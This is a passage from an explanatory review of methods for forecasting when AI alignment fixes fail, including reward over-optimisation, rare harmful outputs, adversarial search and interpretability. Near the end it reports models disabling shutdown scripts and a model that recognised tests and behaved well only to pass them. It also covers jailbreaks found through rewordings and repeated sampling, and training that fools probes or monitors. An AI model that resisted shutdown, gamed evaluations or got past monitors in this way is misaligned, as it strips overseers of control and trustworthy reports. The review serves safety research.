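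In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the peak reward followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit). Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is uncertain. Under both formulas, returns diminish steeply. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter.

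This is good evidence that the pattern isn't a quirk of GPT-3. However, Aouad and colleagues did not test the pattern with human preferences, and they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a model. Using a gold model also leaves out any difference between what people approve of and what they want, as Gao and colleagues had already pointed out.

### Rare failures at deployment scale

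Some failures are too rare to show up in testing. If a model passes 1,000 test questions without a failure after a fix, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from the same amount of testing in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer tomorrow. A question's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Two questions that both got refusals in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred. Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and the researchers forecast how high the highest probabilities will get as the number of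 questions grows.

The method relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that the scores have the shape called a Gumbel tail. The share of questions S(ψ) that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

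log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The score that only one question in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so its forecast is ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of test questions have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. If these points lie on the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by two thirds.

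| Number of questions | Typical highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Low probabilities also add up. If 100,000 questions each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared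 with 34% for the Gumbel method.

The Gumbel forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, because these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence.

In a more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. They drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases. The method also gave useful forecasts of how often different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would make a model choose power-seeking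 answers to multiple-choice questions.

These forecasts meet most of the requirements for an advance warning. They are specific and falsifiable, and they add information even when every answer in a test looked safe. Each tested deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than its sample, whereas a popular model may receive billions of questions. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further but have not checked it at that scale.

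The forecasts also assume that the deployed questions come from the same distribution as the sample. Developers can approximate this by sampling from past use or a small trial release, but users change their habits, and attackers adapt on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment that appeared when the models were asked to answer in the form of a Python string. If the sample had contained no such requests, the assumption would have failed, and the tail of the sample's distribution would not have shown how the models respond to them.

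### Abilities that appear with scale

A developer may also want to know whether a problem absent today will appear in a larger model. Some abilities stay at chance level in small models and then improve quickly as models grow, which is called emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when this improvement would begin, using only models still at chance level.

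They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They describe performance by

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly chance level and A is the rate of improvement once the ability appears. E is the loss at which it appears, and it depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

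E(D) = k(log D)ᶜ + C

The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted k, c and C. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt to get a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The tests used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to predict when larger models in the same series would improve. On MMLU's exam questions, the method worked with checkpoints trained with up to 4.3 times less computing power than the improvement required. The figure was 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. These figures are for the earliest successful prediction on each task, and on school mathematics a failed prediction fell between two successful ones. The larger models already existed, so the tests were retrospective.

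A prediction counted as a success if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true loss, a margin that can cover a big difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast that models like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters, but its loss differs from the loss at the forecast size by only about 0.15 nats.

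A fourfold lead could help a developer who is scaling up gradually, but it is much less useful if the next model uses ten times as much computing power. Snell and colleagues tested only abilities, and they warn that the law may not transfer to models with a different architecture or training method. It is an open question whether the law could forecast an unwanted behaviour. A developer would at least need to name the behaviour and have examples of it for fine-tuning.

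### Accuracy on the line

Another regularity concerns distribution shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image classifiers, on familiar and shifted test sets. They found that accuracy on one often predicted accuracy on the other almost perfectly. The relation is a straight line after each accuracy passes through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%:

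Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + offset

With a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.6, a model that scores 90% on familiar images would score about 75% on shifted ones, and a model that scores 95% would score about 85%. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the fit on a newly collected version of the test set had an R² of 0.997. Changing the model's design, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the line, but not off it. A developer who knows the line for a particular shift can therefore predict a new model's accuracy under that shift without testing it there.

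The line has important exceptions. Models that were 95% accurate on breast tissue images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The line was also unreliable when random noise was added to photographs, and in one version of a task to identify wild animals. In another version of that task, models first trained on a large general collection of images followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

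Finding the line requires correct labels for the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoided this requirement by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. Agreement followed nearly the same line as accuracy when the line for accuracy was strong, and followed only a weak line when accuracy did. A developer could therefore take scattered agreement as a warning not to trust the forecast.

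This check can fail when models learn spurious correlations, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the line then becomes a moon-shaped curve, and that the curve for agreement lies above the one for accuracy. Agreement would then make the models look more accurate than they are. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that score better on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

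Alignment fixes may well resemble the exceptions. A model that has learned to behave well only on questions that look like a safety test has learned a spurious correlation. Its score on that test could improve while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse.

### Why regularities break without notice

A fitted curve summarises what happened under the conditions measured. If a condition stayed constant throughout the measurements, the curve can't show what will happen when it changes. For example, Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, because the models they studied were too weak to do so. They advise caution in extrapolating the laws.

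The reward model's errors can also break the pattern if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Extreme errors are then much more common than under a normal distribution. Developers using RLHF usually penalise KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and giving answers no better than before.

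Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer has an error above x is 1/x². If 1% of an optimised model's answers had errors above 1,000, they would contribute at least 10 points to its average score. If the errors were above 100,000, only 0.01% of answers would be needed to contribute the same amount. The table compares the resulting KL divergence with that for a lighter tail, where the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ.

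| Size of the errors | How often the model exploits them | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the lighter tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | about 10 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | about 10 |

Gaining the same benefit always requires a large departure from the starting model when the errors have a lighter tail, but with a heavy tail the required departure shrinks as the errors become more extreme. In the heavy-tailed case, a developer relying on the over-optimisation curve would see a KL divergence close to zero, where the curve predicts little risk. The rare extreme answers might never have appeared in the data behind the curve.

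The existing evidence is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and most of their tests suggested light tails. When they searched for text that one of the models scored very highly, the best result was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. In theory, optimisation can keep improving the answers if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. But independence probably doesn't hold in practice, and future reward models may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would rule out the failure that heavy tails cause.

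A new generation of models can change several conditions at once. Emergent misalignment is a recent documented case. A trend fitted to the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested would have been nearly flat and failed to predict the much higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Training loss, the measure Zhang and colleagues studied, would not have revealed the problem either.

Developers can reduce the risk by stating in advance the range in which they expect a curve to hold, and by checking its predictions with a few new measurements as soon as the model, the training method or the users change. The checks shorten the warning time, because part of the forecast must wait until the new model exists.

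### Testing the training process

Developers can make a forecast less dependent on a particular model by testing the procedure that produces the models. Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed this in a 2025 talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. He uses "alignment process" to mean the program that developers run to train and align a model. They would run it in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people, and write a test for failure in each one, such as whether the resulting AI takes control.

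If a process fails in a share ε of all environments, it has a (1 − ε)ᵏ chance of passing k independently drawn ones. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 in a row is about 5%, so a process that passes all 300 probably fails in less than 1% of environments drawn the same way. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 environments. Each one requires a complete training run, and Kalai acknowledges that the cost would have to fall before the method is practical.

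Simulation has an advantage for failures that develop slowly or would be too dangerous to observe in reality. Developers can let a simulated disaster run its course, and a varied set of environments may reveal problems that a single, carefully built one would miss. But the guarantee covers only new environments drawn from the same distribution, so it applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from that distribution. Kalai presents this requirement as the awkward part of the proposal. For example, if every simulated person is easier to understand than a real one, a process could pass tests in thousands of environments and still fail with its first real users.

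## What changes when someone is searching for the failure?

Kalai's guarantee and most forecasts from measured regularities assume that new cases resemble those already sampled. Someone who wants a fix to fail searches for inputs that break it instead of drawing them at random, so a low average failure rate may not slow them down much.

### Expected rates and worst cases

Let f(x) be the chance that a model fails on input x. Under natural shift, new inputs follow some distribution D, and the developer needs to know the expected failure rate:

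expected rate = Σ D(x) f(x)

Under adversarial shift, someone chooses from the set S of inputs they are able to send, and the developer needs to know the worst case:

worst case = max f(x) over all x in S

How often an input comes up in ordinary use affects the expected rate but not the worst case.

Suppose a model fails on one natural input in a million. A test of a million independent inputs has about a 63% chance of including at least one failure. Now suppose the model fails exactly when an input has all of 20 particular properties, each of which occurs independently in half of natural inputs. The failure rate is still about one in a million, because 2²⁰ is about a million. But a searcher who can see whether a change brings the model closer to failing can start from any input, change one property at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach a failure in at most 20 trials.

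If the model shows no sign of the failure until all 20 properties are present, the searcher has to guess whole combinations, as with a password. So a rare failure is well protected from a search only if the searcher can't tell when a guess is close.

Language models seem to give a lot away. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times, without trying to defeat any safety training. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Phi-4's estimated chance was about one in a million for the original request and 19% for the worst rewording. Trying all 25 versions five times each takes 125 attempts and would succeed at least 65% of the time. With the original wording, the same odds would take more than a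 million attempts. (The one-in-a-million figure is itself an estimate, too small for the researchers to have checked by ordinary sampling.)

### Selecting inputs against a predictor

Probes, confidence scores and fitted curves work because the signal usually predicts the behaviour on typical inputs, but someone searching for a failure looks for inputs where it doesn't.

If a detector flags 99% of the inputs that make a model fail, one failure in 100 gets past it under natural shift. Someone who can produce failing inputs and see which ones the detector flags needs about 100 of them on average to find one that gets past. They can then reuse that input, which brings the detector's catch rate against them close to zero. A second detector of the same quality raises the average to 10,000 if the two miss failures independently, but it doesn't help if they miss the same ones.

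A high AUC-ROC offers little reassurance here, because it measures how well a predictor ranks random pairs of failures and successes. One that scores 0.99 still ranks 1% of those pairs incorrectly, and a search can concentrate on the failures in those pairs.

Confidence scores can fail even when no one is searching for a failure, as one did when Huang and colleagues rephrased the question in their Harry Potter task. Someone deliberately searching for wording that makes the score fail could presumably find failures at least as bad.

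Fitted curves are vulnerable for a related reason. They describe the general trend in a set of measurements, but searching for failures means looking for the inputs that depart furthest from that trend.

### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers are so easy to fool because they rely partly on features that predict the right label in ordinary images but can be reversed by tiny changes to the image.

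A feature can be both predictive and fragile, as an invented classifier shows. It looks at 400 pixels, each of which averages +0.1 in pictures of cats and −0.1 in pictures of dogs, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is nearly useless for telling them apart, but the average of all 400 has a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the classifier answers "cat" whenever that average is positive, it is right 97.7% of the time.

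| Change to each pixel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.7% |
| 0.2 up or down at random | 97.5% |
| 0.2 towards the wrong label | 2.3% |

The last two changes are the same size, each only a fifth of the noise in one pixel. Deliberate changes add up instead of mostly canceling out as random ones do. A tester who tried only random changes would correctly conclude that the classifier handles them well, but would learn almost nothing about how it handles deliberate ones.

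Later work connects this fragility to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, adding 0.2 of each raises the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as if the target were fully present.

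*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested whether superposition causes this vulnerability by changing how rarely each feature was active, which controls the amount of superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features had settled into opposite pairs. Making features rarer could also affect vulnerability directly, but the paper argues that this should make the networks less vulnerable, which would hide part of superposition's effect.

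*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) comes closest to providing advance warning. In toy models and in vision transformers, which classify images, the arrangement of features helped predict which classes were most susceptible and whether an attack on one model would work on another. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, so other causes are possible.

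None of these experiments tested an alignment fix. A refusal feature that shares its dimensions with thousands of others could plausibly be fragile in the same way, but the evidence so far comes from small networks and image classifiers. If the account is right, the fragility will also be hard to remove, because a robust network would have to represent fewer features and would probably perform worse.

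### When training is the search

Training can also search for the failure without an attacker. When developers optimise a model against a signal, training favours any change that improves the signal, whether or not it improves the behaviour.

Suppose a unit vector u is the direction that drives a harmful behaviour, and a probe reads a slightly different direction v, with u · v = 0.8. On an input with activation h = 10u, the probe reads v · h = 8. If inputs differ only in how far they lie along u, the reading is always 80% of the true strength, so the probe ranks them perfectly. Now a developer trains the model to bring the reading down to zero, and training makes the smallest change to h that does so, which is to subtract 8v. The strength of the behaviour is then

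u · (h − 8v) = 10 − 8 × 0.8 = 3.6

The probe was accurate until the developer trained against it. It now reads zero, even though more than a third of the drive behind the behaviour is still there.

This calculation is an argument about probes, but Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of divergence when they optimised language models against a reward model.

A developer can make a warning signal unreliable even without training on it. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of flawed models, and all of a developer's training runs produce flawed models. If the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, this will take ten runs on average, and the model that passes will still be flawed. A signal is therefore more trustworthy if developers keep it out of training and don't use it repeatedly to choose between models.

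The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, wants to train on a warning signal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The plan calls for an adversarially robust estimator, because training would otherwise probably find and exploit the estimator's mistakes.

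### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer who sees no failures in testing still doesn't know whether an attacker could find one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a random sample. Part of their motivation was that a change in the inputs, especially one chosen by an adversary, can make a rare failure common.

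The researchers studied transformers with one, two or four layers, using sequences of tokens from eight distributions. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The true probabilities, which the researchers measured with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,500 runs of the model. With that many runs, naive sampling would miss a one-in-a-million output about 94% of the time.

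Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the target output more common and then corrects for the change:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × 1[target output on xᵢ]

where p is the original distribution and the last bracket is worth 1 if the output appears and 0 otherwise. If q makes the inputs that trigger the output 1,000 times more common, each hit counts for a thousandth. Five hits in 5,000 samples would then give an estimate of one in a million.

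The other two methods extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score to estimate how often the target would score highest. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. A thousand activations yield a million combinations, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

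Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat naive sampling and that importance sampling did best. But before scoring each method's estimates, they adjusted them using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They did this partly because their error measure becomes infinite when an estimate is zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same benchmark with an error measure that can handle zeros. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, so they estimated the probability as zero, which is the worst possible mistake for a developer who wants a warning. QLD avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

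Parulekar and Liu's own method starts with a population of activations and moves them towards the target output in stages. If about 10% of the population passes each of six stages, the estimated probability of that output is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. Before choosing a method, a developer therefore has to decide how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm.

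The benchmark differs greatly from a deployed model. Its inputs are random tokens without the structure of real sentences, a harmful answer is usually much longer than one token, and Parulekar and Liu's method may find activations that no text could produce. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

### Rare answers from full-size models

Other researchers have applied these ideas to models that people actually use. They fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's randomness leads to a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a copy of the model altered to be more willing to comply, then correct for the alteration as in the formula above. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

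Importance sampling can underestimate the risk if the altered copy rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original can give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can then become unstable or collapse, even if the altered copy gives many harmful answers of other kinds.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered copy. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to compare the unfinished ones. Each answer carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The method makes extra copies of unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, and drops some of the rest. If it replaces an answer of weight 0.01 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

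Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, however they judge which answers look promising. But if they judge poorly, any single estimate can be useless. For example, it might be zero in 99 runs and 100 times too high in the hundredth, and still be right on average.

All three methods estimate f(x) for one prompt at a time. A developer would still have to find the prompts with the highest values, which is the hard part of adversarial shift.

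### Rare failures that no search will find

A search may also miss a real danger, such as a behaviour that appears only after the right password. Knowing how the network works might help here. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that occurs only when three independent conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million, all three hold together in one run out of 10¹⁸ on average, and ordinary sampling would need roughly that many runs to measure the probability. Someone who knows about the three conditions can measure each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

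The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to extract this kind of knowledge from the weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track an approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. They tested this on simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the estimates were sometimes within 30% of the truth for probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure with similar computation.

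These networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC calls the result part of the "base case" of its programme and expects trained networks to be much harder, because training creates patterns that the current approximation leaves out.

### How much effort does a failure take?

The worst case may be too strict a standard. Real attackers have limited time, money and access, and a fix that makes an attack take 100 times as much time or money is worth having even if the attack remains possible. A developer could therefore measure how hard the fix is to break by plotting the share of harmful requests that succeed against the number of attempts.

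Angell and colleagues' data can serve as a basic version of this curve. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models and recorded the share that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

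The last four models look about equally safe on a single answer. After 10,000 answers, Llama-3.1-8B had failed on about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B, a difference that a conventional test would have missed.

Another model judged the answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could matter. If the judge labeled one in 10,000 harmless answers harmful, that alone would make about 63% of requests appear to fail. But only 17.9% appeared to fail for Olmo, so the judge mislabeled at most about one in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers. Unless the judge made many more mistakes on the other models' answers, most of the failures in the higher rows are real.

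An estimate of the ordinary failure rate gives a useful upper limit on how often the weakest attackers can succeed. If an attacker's method makes no input more than k times as likely as it is in ordinary use, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. With an ordinary rate of one in a billion and a k of one million, the attacker would succeed at most 0.1% of the time. An attacker who draws n ordinary inputs and sends the most promising one has a k of at most n. A guided search has no such limit, because it can go straight to an input that would almost never come up in ordinary use.

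The developer can also use the weights to estimate failure rates that an outside attacker would need many more attempts to discover. This advantage disappears if the weights are public.

A measurement of the effort needed to break a fix applies only to the search that the tester tried. Angell and colleagues' table describes someone who repeats the same request, and their experiment with rewordings shows how misleading that can be. The effort can also fall sharply after the first success. If one person spends a month finding an input that works and then publishes it, everyone else can copy it in seconds. Effort measurements are therefore most useful for comparing two fixes under the same search, or for showing that a fix is already too easy to break. They are much weaker evidence that a fix is safe, and developers need to repeat them whenever a better search becomes available.

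### What each kind of understanding still offers

The table compares the five kinds of understanding under both shifts. "Measured" means an experiment supports the entry, and "argument" means only reasoning supports it.

| Kind of understanding | Natural shift | Adversarial shift |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and features | Measured: a persona feature rose in some models that passed the standard test. The rate of false alarms is unknown. | Measured: several known types of attack produced activations close to those of safe requests. Argument: new attacks will do the same. |
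| Verified causal abstractions | Measured: counterfactual simulation predicted errors best in eight of ten shifts, in one fairly small model. | Argument: a search could find inputs that the verified mechanism handles normally but an earlier step misjudges. |
| Models of training dynamics | Measured: returning a model to an earlier state was easier than moving it forwards. The rate of drift is hard to predict. | Measured, where training is the search: nine of ten recorded forecasts named the right loophole, in one small model. Argument, where a person searches over inputs: the theory doesn't identify which inputs will work. |
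| Training-data attribution | Measured: scores partly identified the examples behind emergent misalignment, mostly after it had appeared. | Measured: removing the riskiest-scoring fifth of the data cut an automated attack's success rate by about 5 to 11 percentage points. Argument: the scores don't show which attacks will still work. |
| Measured regularities | Measured: some forecasts held well beyond the sampled range, as long as conditions stayed similar. | Measured: curves for repeated sampling and for optimisation against a reward model. Argument: a stronger search can do better than the curve predicts. |

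Among the recorded forecasts in the adversarial column, those from models of training dynamics did best because Lyu and colleagues knew how the search worked. Nobody has that information about a human attacker, who can change methods after reading about the defence.

Verified causal abstractions are the only kind with no measurement in that column. Researchers could next take one of Huang and colleagues' tasks and search for inputs on which the model is wrong but counterfactual simulation still gives a high score. If such inputs took far more effort to find than ordinary errors, that would be some evidence that a verified mechanism can give warning even when someone is trying to get around it.

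## Is partial understanding enough?

Nobody fully understands how any large language model works, so every warning described so far about such a model came from partial understanding. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used ten persona features without understanding the other two million. Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what a developer wants to conclude, because showing that a fix is unsafe takes much less understanding than showing that it is safe.

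### Alarms and all-clears

Researchers can warn that a fix may fail once they find a single mechanism that can bring the unwanted behaviour back. When Lee, Bai and colleagues made seven neurons easier to activate, GPT-2 became toxic again, which showed that the fix was reversible whatever the rest of the network was doing. To conclude that a fix will hold, researchers need grounds for believing that no such mechanism exists anywhere in the network, including the parts nobody examined.

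Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a search that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of such a circuit. Suppose also that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the search would always recognise it. The chance that the model has one is then

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07

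The search has lowered the chance only from 10% to about 7%, whereas finding the circuit would have raised it to 100%. Even a search that covered 90% of the computation would leave a chance of about 1%, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic.

Real searches do worse than this because they can miss a circuit in the part they cover, and because researchers tend to start with the parts that are easiest to analyse, which may be less likely to contain a deception circuit. Nobody knows how to measure the 30% figure for a real model, either. Barez and colleagues therefore want reports to state exactly what the researchers examined, for example that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component contributed to the output). They add that a circuit sufficient to produce a behaviour may not be the only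 one. A team could remove it and report success while a backup pathway still produced the behaviour.

An alarm can also be wrong because researchers missed something. Networks show self-repair, in which other components partly compensate when researchers disable one, so a mechanism may matter less than it seems. The sycophancy feature in the Qwen models did affect sycophancy, but it was a poor guide to refusal. Researchers can guard against such mistakes by intervening in the running model and observing the behaviour they are worried about, because the result then reflects how the rest of the network responds. No single experiment can guard against mistakes in an all-clear in this way.

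### The case for near-complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He argues that the better developers understand why an alignment method works, the more likely it is to keep working, "or at least warn you before it fails". He compares working without that understanding to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away, which leaves the developer with no idea which later change will bring it back.

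His best evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and it left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team at OpenAI has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test, in which the team replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average over all the pretraining text, not just over text from the task.

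However, the team found these circuits in new models that it had trained to be easy to interpret. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models but has not shown this. He says that even in the new models, randomly chosen neurons and connections are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding. He takes this as a reason to value rigour more, and thinks that a fully interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, may be possible.

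A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raises what is essentially the all-clear problem. To answer a question about a network with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which requires knowing the whole network in detail. Settling for a good but fallible argument would mean giving up the goal of full understanding, and self-repair makes even that kind of argument difficult. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that a terabyte-sized model may not compress into an explanation that a person can grasp.

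### The case for working with less

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda had led the study that worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, so he knows what it takes to fully understand a tiny network. His team now picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

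The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was an important reason for the change. The team had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would hold up better under distribution shift than ordinary probes, and this was mostly wrong. The autoencoders still helped researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for. But they left a large part of each activation unexplained, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away.

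Simple methods can reveal a lot about a model's behavior, as a study of shutdown resistance shows. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, so the researchers predicted that clarifying the priority would make it comply. When they added a sentence giving shutdown priority, the model always complied. They made and confirmed this prediction without looking inside the network.

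Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instruction. The explanation seems to have been right for Gemini, but it gave no warning that the same fix would fail in another company's models. Nanda's team suspects that models specialised for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but couldn't check this because the models are closed.

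### Steering a model that knew it was being tested

The pragmatic side's best example is a misleading test result. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

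The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet's internals, but they could still tell from the direction that the 0% result couldn't be trusted. Features from sparse autoencoders, which took the field years to develop, did no better.

The 8% is harder to interpret because the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. The experiment would also have been much less informative if the rate had stayed at 0%. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't bring out the misbehaviour, so a researcher who had tried only those might have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

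### Searching for a hidden objective

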